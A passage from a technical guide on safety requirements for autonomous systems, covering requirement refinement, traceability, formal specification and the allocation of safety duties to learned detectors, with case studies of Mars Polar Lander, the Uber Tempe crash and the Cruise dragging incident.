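If a team knows the contract for the whole system and for every component but one, it can calculate the weakest requirement on the remaining component that still lets the system meet its contract. This calculation is called the quotient. Damera and colleagues use it to write the controller's requirement, so that the requirement automatically includes what perception and the drive need from the controller. *Pacti* (2023) instead derives the requirements for a self-driving car's object detector, including minimum true positive rates, from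 the car's safety contract and the controller's contract.

The calculation cannot show that a trained detector meets the resulting contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which must allow for everything the real module does, at least over part of the environment, and still be tight enough to keep the whole system safe. A contract loose enough to cover all of a detector's errors may be too loose to prove the system safe. Earlier work cited in the paper built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. These proofs depend on the data, because a contract may not cover an error that never appeared in it.

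### Why a link is not enough

Many teams document a refinement by linking requirements in a database or ticking cells in a matrix. *Advanced Traceability*, a textbook chapter, describes a defence contractor's office just before an audit. The requirements document lay along one side of the floor and the code listing along the other, with string taped between them. The string showed which statements were connected, but gave no reason to believe that the code satisfied the requirements.

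The chapter's main example is a military vehicle that must be able to cross "terrain type 4A". Links connect this to three requirements: power to all wheels, at least 25 centimetres of ground clearance, and a weight of no more than 1.5 tonnes. From the links alone, an outsider can see that the three requirements are relevant but cannot judge whether they are enough. A satisfaction argument supplies the reasoning. Terrain 4A is soft, wet mud that can support half a tonne per axle, and the vehicle has three axles, so it can weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. Anyone can now check the arithmetic and see that a two-axle version would have to weigh no more than a tonne.

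Dick, Hull and Jackson (2017), in the later edition of *Advanced Traceability*, call this practice rich traceability, which means capturing the design intent as a rationale. The rationale also records whether the lower requirements are all needed or are alternatives. For example, a cooker that must boil ten litres of water in four minutes can use either an electric plate or both a gas ring and sufficient gas pressure. Plain links from the requirement to these three items would not show whether the cooker needs all of them.

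For the warehouse robot, the argument might read:

> The robot will satisfy this requirement by slowing to 1 metre per second when perception reports anyone within 6 metres ahead, and by stopping when that person is in the path. The robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, including the distance the person walks. The perception, planning and braking requirements are all necessary. The argument assumes a dry floor, a clear view down the aisle, a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second, and that nobody enters the path less than 2.25 metres ahead.

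The opening words follow the chapter's advice to begin each argument with "This requirement will be satisfied by", which makes it harder to write something that is not an argument. If the reasoning relies on a computer model, the argument should name it. In the chapter's railway example, a limit of 250 minutes between London Euston and Glasgow depends on a timetable model, so engineers know to rerun it if the line speeds change. A warehouse team that relies on a braking simulation should likewise name the simulation in its argument.

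Recording assumptions is useful years later. A series of accidents on the New York underground in the 1970s came from an assumption about how far trains travel while stopping. The assumption was true when engineers designed the signalling, but the trains had since become heavier, while the signalling software had not changed. Heavier bins could cause the same problem for the warehouse robot, and the warehouse manager would know to ask about them only if the assumption about the load had been recorded.

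Hawkins and colleagues also say that just stating a relationship between requirements at different tiers is not enough, and suggest that rich traceability can help. Reviewers should read each requirement together with its argument and the requirements below it. They also need to compare the arguments with one another, because two requirements can each have a sound argument and still conflict.

### Making requirements formal: the robot-assisted dressing study

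Writing requirements in a formal language means settling details that ordinary prose leaves open. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, did this for a robot that helps people dress. They started from 146 requirements from a hazard analysis and used FRET, a NASA tool. Its structured English has slots for when a requirement applies, which component it concerns, what the component must do, how soon, and with what probability. FRET then translates each sentence into temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order and timing of events.

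Two researchers did the work over ten weeks. An expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET checked every result, and the discussions with the robot expert took about ten hours. The 146 requirements became 117 distinct formal ones.

| Original wording | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Take corrective action "in a timely manner" | Within 30 seconds |
| Detect potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" | Immediately, with a probability of at least 0.9 |
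| Stop on losing track of the user | Stop "immediately", meaning at the same step of the model's clock |
| Track the user, alert them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop | Three separate requirements |

The numbers came from the dressing expert's experience with laboratory experiments. In another requirement, "timely" became five clock steps instead of 30 seconds. These are reasonable starting points, but nobody derived them from an acceptable level of harm. Taken literally, 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten at the moment it arises, and 30 seconds is a long time if a sleeve is twisting someone's arm. "Immediately" is exact in the logic but gives the builders no time limit, since a physical robot always takes some time to stop.

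Some requirements split and others turned out to demand the same thing, so the fall from 146 to 117 does not mean that the team dropped 29 requirements. The "and/or" requirement in the table came from the hazard of a user obstructing the robot's path. One of its three parts, to pause and remind the user to keep still, matched a requirement from a different stage of dressing. Chakraborty and colleagues kept both original records and linked them to a single formula, so anyone who later wants to relax the formula can see both hazards that depend on it.

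In one case the match was false. One requirement was to listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another was to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which requires the audio to stop once the robot detects speech. A robot with a broken microphone would satisfy that formula because it would never detect speech. The formula omitted the requirement to listen, and only a comparison with the original sentences could reveal the omission.

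The team also checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that a robot could satisfy all of them at once, whatever the user and the surroundings do. Realisability is a stronger condition than consistency in KAOS. For example, "stop for people in the path" and "never stop in front of the fire exit" are consistent, because a robot can meet both if people stay away from the exit, but no robot can meet both whatever people do.

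The checks found that one requirement conflicted with two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk. The other two required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming, when speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. The proposed repair makes the robot use several means before confirming in ambiguous or risky situations too. The team repeated the check but did not report the outcome, so it is not known whether the repair worked. Such a check would also miss a flaw in the new wording, which specifies what must happen before a confirmation but no longer requires one, so a robot that never confirmed anything would comply. Unless another requirement requires the robot to confirm, the repair drops part of the original intent.

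The checks also exposed missing assumptions about the robot's initial state in four of the team's six categories of requirements. However, the checker crashed on one group of requirements and ran out of time on several others. It also ignored all probabilities, including the 0.9. The team checked one category at a time, so it could have missed conflicts between requirements in different categories.

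FRET also lets users arrange requirements as parents and children, but these links are only for organisation. They are not evidence that meeting the child requirements guarantees that the parent is met.

### What formal notation can and cannot settle

When requirements are written as formulas, a tool can often determine whether the lower-level requirements imply the higher-level one, whether any machine could satisfy them all, and which sequence of events would violate them. Careful people make mistakes on these questions, and the dressing study shows that experts can miss the answers when requirements are written in ordinary prose.

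No tool can determine whether 30 seconds is soon enough, whether the floor will be dry, or whether "person" in the formula covers someone lying under a shelf. A tool also can't find a hazard that nobody wrote down. People who know the work have to judge these things, using evidence from the place where the robot will operate.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee proved about a model of a system holds for the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and the papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. Proofs about robots with learned components therefore tend to be least explicit about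 those components, which are the hardest parts of the robot to predict.

### REAL: looking for counterexamples by testing

Nobody can prove that a learned detector meets its requirement, so the alternative is to search for situations in which the refinement fails. Bennaceur and colleagues' REAL framework (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail) combines KAOS with this kind of search. It starts with a first version of the system, in this case a car that must brake for pedestrians, and a model of its goals. A program then generates simulated scenes from a grammar of pedestrians, surroundings and behaviours, and prioritises those that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

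The engineers first ask whether a failure happened in conditions the car is supposed to handle. They exclude failures in extreme fog as outside the operating domain but count those in 50% fog. They then group the remaining failures into obstacles, the KAOS term for conditions that prevent a goal from being met. In the experiments, the obstacles were the small apparent size of children, poor contrast with the background, and fog.

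Engineers can remove an obstacle by changing the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several changes to a car that consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenes that had failed before, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; in 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
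| Retraining on 50 labelled failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The paper attributes the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. At 50 kilometres an hour, the extra time adds about 2 centimetres of travel, so something else probably contributed.

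Gentle braking is the most interesting change for refinement because the detector stays the same, yet the team would have to rewrite the requirements on both the detector and the braking controller, and the argument that connects them. In the original refinement, the car braked only after a confident detection. The new one makes the braking controller partly responsible for uncertain detections.

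Changing the assumptions takes the least work and is the easiest option to misuse. A team can make the implication hold again by assuming that the car does not operate in fog, but this protects pedestrians only if something keeps the car out of fog.

The evidence for REAL is modest. The experiments used a simulator and a single learned component, with only five runs per type of pedestrian in fog. No outside stakeholders helped judge which failures were acceptable, and the experiments did not compare REAL with another way of working. The improvements came from standard repairs such as retraining, while REAL provided the reasons for choosing them and the links back to the goals. The process may also never end, because one repair can cause a new failure elsewhere. For example, adjusting the detector to miss fewer children also made the car brake needlessly more often. The search is also limited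 to situations its grammar can describe. The reported experiments varied size, clothing, distance, direction and weather, so they could not show how the car responds to a pedestrian who falls over in front of it.

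## How the original intent gets lost, and how to catch it

Engineers can prove that a set of requirements implies the one above it, or search for counterexamples and find none, and still build a robot that hurts people. Both methods work only on written requirements, and nobody writes down everything a top-level requirement is meant to achieve.

### Why some of the intent stays unwritten

One reason the original intent gets lost is that, as in ordinary software, later design decisions call for detail that nobody had when they wrote the top-level requirement. Hawkins and colleagues add that an autonomous system's surroundings can be too complex to describe in full. They therefore want engineers at every tier to consider what the inherited requirement may have left out.

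One of the warehouse robot's requirements is "If the robot touches a person, then the robot shall stop until a worker releases it." Its writers pictured a worker walking up to the robot, seeing whether anyone was hurt or trapped, and pressing a button. They didn't mention looking because nobody could press the button without doing it. A year later, the designer of the fleet software adds a release command to the supervisor's screen in the office, which saves a long walk. The supervisor is a worker, so the design meets the requirement as written, but the supervisor can now release the robot without seeing that a person's foot is caught under it.

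The writers weren't careless. The question of where the worker should stand did not arise until somebody thought of releasing robots from a distance.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They trace the gap to three sources.

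One reason the original intent gets lost is the environment. A city street holds road users of every size, speed and ability, and it keeps changing as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt to driverless cars. Another reason is the system itself. It needs several kinds of sensor to compensate for each other's weaknesses and complex software to combine them, and its information about its surroundings is always incomplete.

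The remaining source is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A human driver who finds an obstacle in the lane may cross a solid white line to get round it, although traffic law forbids it. An ordinary car's specification doesn't have to cover this, but for a driverless car somebody has to decide when the software may cross the line and write that down. This source deserves the most attention when engineers adapt requirements from a machine with a human operator. A forklift's specification can safely omit "look underneath before moving off after a bump", because the driver will do it anyway. If engineers copy that specification for a robot, the check will be missing from the robot's requirements.

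Machine learning lets developers supply examples of behaviour that they cannot specify. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem of capturing the intent. Developers no longer have to write a specification that matches the intent, but they must show that the learned behaviour does.

They also describe how car makers reduce the gap. The makers restrict where the car drives, confine learned components to narrow tasks with independent checks, and leave fewer decisions to the car, for instance by having it stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous. These measures all limit what the car can do. The roadside stop also needs its own requirements, as Cruise's crash in San Francisco later showed.

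### Six ways to lose intent

The table lists six ways in which intent gets lost between one tier and the next. The examples are from the warehouse robot.

| What goes wrong | Example | Sign that a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | "Keep the brakes applied until the robot has stopped" becomes "apply the brakes" | An *until*, *while* or *unless* in the higher requirement has no counterpart below |
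| An assumption goes unstated | The stopping distance is long enough only if the person stands still | A number has no recorded derivation, or the argument lists no assumptions about people |
| A measurable proxy replaces the goal | "Report people in time to stop" becomes "achieve a recall of 0.99 on the test images" | The team could raise the score without making anyone safer |
| A response is right locally and wrong for the situation | When the fire alarm sounds, the robot clears its aisle by driving to its parking bay, against the flow of people leaving | One trigger always produces the same response, and nobody has listed the situations in which that response does harm |
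| A case falls between two components | The detector labels a crouching person "unknown object", and the planner stops only for "person" | One component can produce an output that no requirement on the next component covers |
| A class of people or objects drops out | The hazard record includes people lying down, but the detector's requirement covers only people who stand or walk | The list in the lower requirement is shorter than the list in the hazard record |

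Proxies are hard to spot because replacing a vague aim with something testable usually looks like an improvement. Burton and colleagues give the example of AI Clinician, which advises intensive-care staff on treating sepsis. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The intent is to cure the patient, but the specification is to choose actions that will probably lead to higher-scoring states. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A reviewer could have found this problem by listing what doctors look at and checking which items are missing from the 48 variables. A detector's average recall can also be a misleading proxy, because it can hide a cluster of misses.

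Cases that fall between components go unnoticed because no team is responsible for them. In the case of the crouching person, the detector and planner teams can each show that their component met its requirements, and no test fails.

### Mars Polar Lander: the missing sentence

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent on 3 December 1999. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (Albee, Battel and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the lander's software had probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

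Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within about 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The system engineers had written a requirement that should have dealt with this. The table paraphrases the requirements for the whole system and those that reached the software team.

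| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere. | Read each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing. |
| 1, continued. Do not use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). | *Nothing* |
| 2. Test each sensor before using its readings, and ignore it if it seems to have failed. | When touchdown detection is switched on, mark a sensor as bad if it signals touchdown twice in a row. |
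| 3. Treat two touchdown readings in a row from one sensor as a landing. | Treat two touchdown readings in a row from any good sensor as a landing. |

The failure probably went like this:

1. The legs unfolded, and the jolt made at least one sensor signal touchdown for two readings in a row.
2. The software stored the result "this leg has touched down".
3. The jolt passed and the sensor read correctly again, but the software did not clear the stored result.
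4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked the sensor's current readings, found nothing wrong and switched on touchdown detection.
5. The stored result was still there, so the software shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister spacecraft twice under Mars-like conditions. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cause the shutdown. The fix was a single line of code that clears the stored result. But no flight data confirm the explanation, and according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigators could not rule out other causes.

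In this case the investigators themselves found that the sentence about not using the readings was lost between tiers. It was missing from the software requirements, and they found that this contributed to the error. The unit tests didn't cover it either, because they checked only the written software requirements. A separate review by the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) identified inadequate software design and system testing as the underlying fault. The two accounts are compatible, since good testing might have caught the error even with the sentence missing.

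It is less certain that the sentence would have saved the lander. Even the system requirement did not mention false signals from the legs. A programmer who read "do not use the readings until 40 metres" could reasonably have taken it to mean "do not act on them", and the faulty software did not act on them until 40 metres. With the reason attached ("because the legs trigger the sensors when they unfold"), storing the result would have been an obvious mistake. This is an interpretation, not a finding of the investigation, but it strongly supports passing the reason down with the requirement.

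### Uber in Tempe: a person without a category

In Tempe, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour (45 mph) when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

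| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
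| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

News reports at the time focused on one sentence from an earlier NTSB document: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). The final report describes a more complicated failure than leaving out a class of people. The software predicted movement partly from a typical goal for each kind of object, such as following the lane. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their past movement to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian.

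The handling of changed labels did more damage. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It can be reasonable for perception to correct a label, and for prediction to disregard a history that belonged to a different kind of object. But the interaction between the two components made a person who was hard to classify appear to be standing still or following a lane.

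The car had enough room to stop. The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. A car at this speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's figures.

The software recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but another measure then held back the brakes for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The software did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.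 The car was still doing about 63 kilometres an hour (39 mph) just before it struck the pedestrian. The delay made sense as a remedy for false alarms, but it was safe only if the operator was watching the road, and she had been looking down at her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and failure to deal with operators' complacency among the contributing factors. It did not analyse the crash as a loss of intent between requirements. That reading fits the record of how the software worked, but the published evidence does not show what requirements, if any, Uber had written on these points. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

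### Cruise in San Francisco: the right manoeuvre at the wrong time

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour (18.6 mph), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 6 metres.

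According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was meant to "minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible" after a collision. It would often pull over out of traffic and otherwise stay where it was, depending on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

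Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The industry calls the resulting stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A requirement to "reach a minimal risk condition after a collision" can therefore sound as if it covers the person who has been hit when it doesn't.

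Cruise treated this as a defect in the subsystem that detects collisions, which would mean the rule was sound and the car misapplied it. It reported that the car would have stayed still with its software update. But the intent may also have been lost, because the features Cruise lists all describe the collision and none describes where the person is afterwards. The design also let one uncertain judgement about the type of impact decide whether the car moved. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again, because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who was probably hit and whom it then lost track of. The remote staff connected only when the car was already pulling over.

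Koopman also quotes from the technical investigation that Cruise commissioned, which found no hardware or software failure. The investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and found out more before driving on. This matches Burton and colleagues' point about transferred decisions, since nobody needs to specify "check before you move" for a human driver. Describing the crash as an intent lost in refinement is again an interpretation, because Cruise has not published the requirements behind the manoeuvre, and the law firm whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator did not review the vehicles' safety.

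The recall covered 950 units of the software. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would have between one such collision every two years and about five a year. Tests on public roads could easily miss something so rare, but a reviewer can find it by asking "what if the person is under the car?"

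### Reading upward, and then down again

A reviewer can check for lost intent by starting from a component's requirement and following the links up to the hazard, asking at each step what harm the requirement helps to prevent and under what conditions. For the warehouse robot's office release command, the links lead from "release a stopped robot on the supervisor's command", through "stop until a worker releases it", to the hazard of a robot injuring someone it has touched. The reviewer then has to explain how the release protects the injured person. It does so only if somebody looks before releasing the robot, which the supervisor can't do from the office.

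A reviewer who reads upward starts from requirements that exist, so they cannot find one that is missing. On Mars Polar Lander, the software requirements omitted the 40-metre limit, so a reviewer had nothing to trace upward from. A reviewer therefore also has to read downward, clause by clause. The lander's missing sentence was the second half of a numbered requirement whose first half had reached the software team, so a database link from that requirement to the software requirements would have looked complete.

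Hawkins and colleagues warn that comparing the meaning of two tiers is often harder for autonomous systems than for traditional ones, because the semantic gaps can be so large.

### Looking for harm that breaks no requirement

In the case of the worker who steps out from the shelf 3 metres ahead of the robot, every component meets its requirement and the robot still hits the worker. To find other cases like this, a reviewer can assume that every component does only what its requirement demands and that everything else goes as badly as possible, using the accidents to decide where to begin.

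| What to try | Accident | Version for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A false signal appears briefly and then clears | Mars Polar Lander | The bump sensor triggers when a heavy bin drops into place, then reads normally |
| An object's label keeps changing | Uber | A worker pushing a trolley is "person" in one image and "trolley" in the next |
| The person expected to step in does nothing | Uber | The supervisor is on the phone when the alert appears |
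| Someone disappears from view at close range | Cruise | A worker trips and ends up below the camera's field of view |
| An automatic response begins with a person in contact with the robot | Cruise | The robot heads for its charger while someone's sleeve is caught on the bin |

For each line, the reviewer works out what each component must do under its requirements, then whether anyone gets hurt. If someone does, a requirement or an assumption is missing. In the case of the worker with the trolley, the detector's label changes from person to trolley. If the detector has to report "every person ahead" in each image, that change violates its requirement. If it only has to report each person by 6 metres, a single correct image at that distance is enough, and what the tracker and planner do next depends on whether anyone has written a requirement for the label change.

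Simulation can extend this search beyond what people can work through on paper, though somebody still has to think of including a case such as a person under the robot. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using simulation to validate the safe operating concept before the whole robot exists, for example by feeding recorded sensor data into a simulation of the robot's responses.

### Asking outsiders to restate the purpose

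People tend to read their own intent into a requirement they wrote, so it is hard for them to notice when the text leaves it out. A reviewer can test for this by giving the lower-level requirements, without the hazard record, to someone who did not write them, and asking what harm each one is meant to prevent and when it has to work. The reviewer then compares the answers with the record. If the reader thinks the office release command is there to save walking time, the requirement no longer conveys its safety purpose, and the next designer will probably misread it too.

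Hawkins and colleagues particularly want the outsiders consulted on the safe operating concept to include the system's developers and operators. On the warehouse floor, these include the people who restock the shelves, who know how often they kneel. At lower tiers, the outsiders include the engineers responsible for the neighbouring hardware.

On Mars Polar Lander, a test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false touchdown signals. Two weeks later, the software team formally reviewed the touchdown code. The review was well attended, but the sensor engineer was not there, and nobody raised the false signals. Albee and colleagues recommended that hardware engineers attend reviews of any software that depends on their equipment.

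### What evidence there is that these checks work

The evidence comes mainly from individual projects, and some of it is discouraging. Reviews of the lander software's requirements, design, code and test plans all missed the touchdown error. An engineer testing the sister spacecraft found it by accident, after pressing the touchdown simulation button too early and releasing it. Later in the test, the engines shut down when they should have kept running. The early press was a brief false signal, the case in the first line of the table above. One deliberate test of this kind before launch could have exposed the fault.

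In the same investigation, engineers had more success working back from harm. After the loss, they drew up a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and branches down into its possible causes. They used it to find a second error, in software meant to switch to a backup radio receiver if commands stopped arriving. After landing, the software would switch only if it had already received a command, which is impossible if the main receiver has failed. The reviews had missed this error, and the tests had missed it because the testers always sent a command after each simulated landing. Albee and colleagues suggested drawing up such trees before planning the tests. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the mission had failed, and a team reviewing a robot that seems to work may search less hard.

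Comparing requirements with their original wording has also found lost intent, as with the dressing robot's two requirements that had wrongly become one formula. The hazard analyses for MammoBot led to changes in all 19 of its original requirements. These results show that a structured second review finds things to correct, but not how many problems remained or whether the corrections prevented injuries.

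A team can test how well its reviewers notice lost intent. Before a review, someone copies the requirements and plants omissions in the copy, perhaps by deleting an "until", removing "lying down" from a list and cutting the second half of a two-part requirement. If the reviewers find only three of ten planted omissions, the team has good reason to think they are missing real ones too.

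## Deciding what the learned component is responsible for

If the model fails to detect a person, how much harm can result depends on whether another part of the robot would catch the mistake. The warehouse robot described so far has nothing else that would catch it. The team can add another sensor or a runtime monitor, and each choice moves requirements onto the model or away from it.

Some safety requirements do not need to be allocated to the learned component. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained fire detector that runs on small satellites. The alert system has four safety requirements. It must locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, identify 95% of the active fires the instrument captures, and raise no more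 false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The detector is partly responsible for all of these except the three-hour limit, which depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how long communication takes.

The same reasoning sets a time limit for the warehouse robot's detector. At full speed, the gap between the robot and a person walking towards it closes by 35 centimetres from one image to the next. The first straight-aisle calculation had a margin of 25 centimetres, so a single late image would use up that margin.

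### The detector alone

If the camera and detector are the only protection, they must meet every requirement about finding people. The detector has to report each person by the time the robot is 6 metres away and keep reporting them until the robot has stopped, whether the person is standing, kneeling or lying down, in all the lighting the operating domain allows.

A driverless truck's system for detecting people must reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the truck meets someone in its path ten times an hour, and the team counts each person missed for a whole encounter as a dangerous failure, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million encounters. This limit assumes that the camera, tracker and brakes never fail.

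This design is attractive because the robot needs only one cheap sensor, which can tell a person from a carton. But the team would have to demonstrate that extremely low miss probability by testing.

### A safety scanner that stops the robot

A safety laser scanner measures the distance to objects in one flat plane around the robot. It stops the robot when anything enters a set zone ahead, without recognising what it is. Most mobile robots use such scanners to define their safety perimeter, according to All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots*.

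If the robot has a scanner, the team may want to claim that the detector only improves efficiency, for instance by steering the robot towards quieter aisles. They can check this claim by assuming the detector gives the worst possible output and seeing whether every safety requirement still holds.

On this robot, the scanner can't always prevent a collision when the detector misses a person. The robot is supposed to slow to 1 metre per second whenever someone is within 6 metres ahead, even if they are beside the path. The scanner can't apply that rule because the shelves are always within 6 metres and it can't tell a shelf from a person. If the detector misses a worker at a shelf 3 metres ahead, the robot continues at full speed, and the scanner triggers a stop only once the worker steps into the path, which is too late to prevent a collision. The detector therefore has a safety requirement,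 regardless of how the design document classifies it.

The team can remove that requirement by limiting the robot to 1 metre per second in every aisle. The scanner then needs a clear zone of 2.25 metres, and the detector can miss everyone without causing a collision that the scanner would have prevented. One requirement remains on the software around the detector, which may use the detector's output to slow or reroute the robot but must never let it shrink the scanner's zone or cancel a stop. At that speed, a 60-metre aisle takes a minute instead of half a minute. The scanner also covers only its slice, so the team needs another measure for an arm that reaches out at the height of the bins.

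### Sharing the task

The team can keep the higher speed by making the scanner responsible for stopping and the detector for slowing down. A miss by the detector then matters only when the robot is at full speed and someone steps into its path between 2.25 and 4.25 metres ahead. Suppose this happens in one encounter in a hundred, or once every ten hours. If the team allocates the whole safety target to the detector, the detector may miss one in 100,000 of these people, a hundred times the rate allowed when it worked alone.

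This weaker requirement depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, so somebody has to measure how often people step out, and measure it again when the shelving or the staff change. These people are also harder to detect than most, since they are often kneeling or half hidden by a shelf. The requirement should therefore name them as a separate group.

### When a second sensor earns a weaker requirement

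Suppose tests show that the detector misses one in 1,000 of the people the robot must slow down for, which is 100 times the allowed rate. The team proposes adding a second camera with its own detector and having the robot slow down if either detector reports a person.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give similar examples in their safety-argument templates for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. If two cameras each have a recall of 0.85 and fail independently, both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time. Five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, reach 0.991 by majority vote. The calculations are correct, but the results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The table shows what happens on the warehouse robot when each detector misses one person in 1,000 on average but the two share a cause of failure.

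| Shared cause | Both miss the same person | Compared with the limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ten times better than required |
| Half of each detector's misses happen in dim aisles, where 1% of encounters take place | About 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 times too many |
| Half of each detector's misses are people in a posture that neither training set contains | About 1 in 2,000 | 50 times too many |

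In the dim aisles, each detector misses 5% of people (0.0005 ÷ 0.01). Even if they fail independently there, both miss 0.25% of the people in those aisles, or 1 in 40,000 of all encounters. With the missing posture, both detectors fail every time, so the second camera only halves the number of misses.

Bloomfield and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rain and unfamiliar objects. Rain degrades several sensors, but their errors will probably differ, so the system can detect the problem. If an object never appeared in the training data, the sensors may all miss it consistently. To claim independence, a team has to identify possible shared causes and argue why each does not apply. Where possible, it should use the miss probability for the worst conditions instead of the average.

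SACE (Hawkins et al.) says that redundancy needs diversity, since identical components fail on the same inputs. It suggests using separate development teams or giving each component a different specification, but warns that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. If two teams train their components on the company's only set of aisle images, both components would still be missing the same cases from their training data.

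Combining different detection methods can help a robot detect people whom one method misses. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* describes a research design called Safety Net, which combines object and body-part detection with analysis of depth and motion. The motion analysis may catch a moving person whom the object detector misses because their posture is unfamiliar. But all these methods use camera images, so poor light could affect them all at once. A laser scanner provides its own light, which removes that shared cause of failure, although a power fault or a collision that misaligns both sensors could still disable the scanner and cameras together.

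The team can also look for shared causes directly by running both detectors on the same recorded encounters. If each misses 10 people in 10,000 encounters and the misses are independent, the expected number of shared misses is only 0.01, so even one is a strong warning. The missing posture in the table would produce about five shared misses. The dim aisles would produce a shared miss in only about one such test in five, so finding none doesn't prove independence.

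### Limiting what the learned part can command

A runtime monitor can check the robot's commands instead of looking for people a second time. On the warehouse robot, a conventional program could read the clear distance ahead, *d*, from the safety scanner and allow a speed *v* only if

v²/4 + 1.25v + 0.75 ≤ d

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. The left side is the clearance the robot needs to stop before a person walking towards it, as in the earlier calculations but for any speed. The monitor orders a stop when less than 0.75 metres is clear. A learned planner could propose any speed it liked, and the monitor would reduce it. The same arrangement works for a robot whose single model turns images directly into motor commands, since the monitor sits between the model and the motors.

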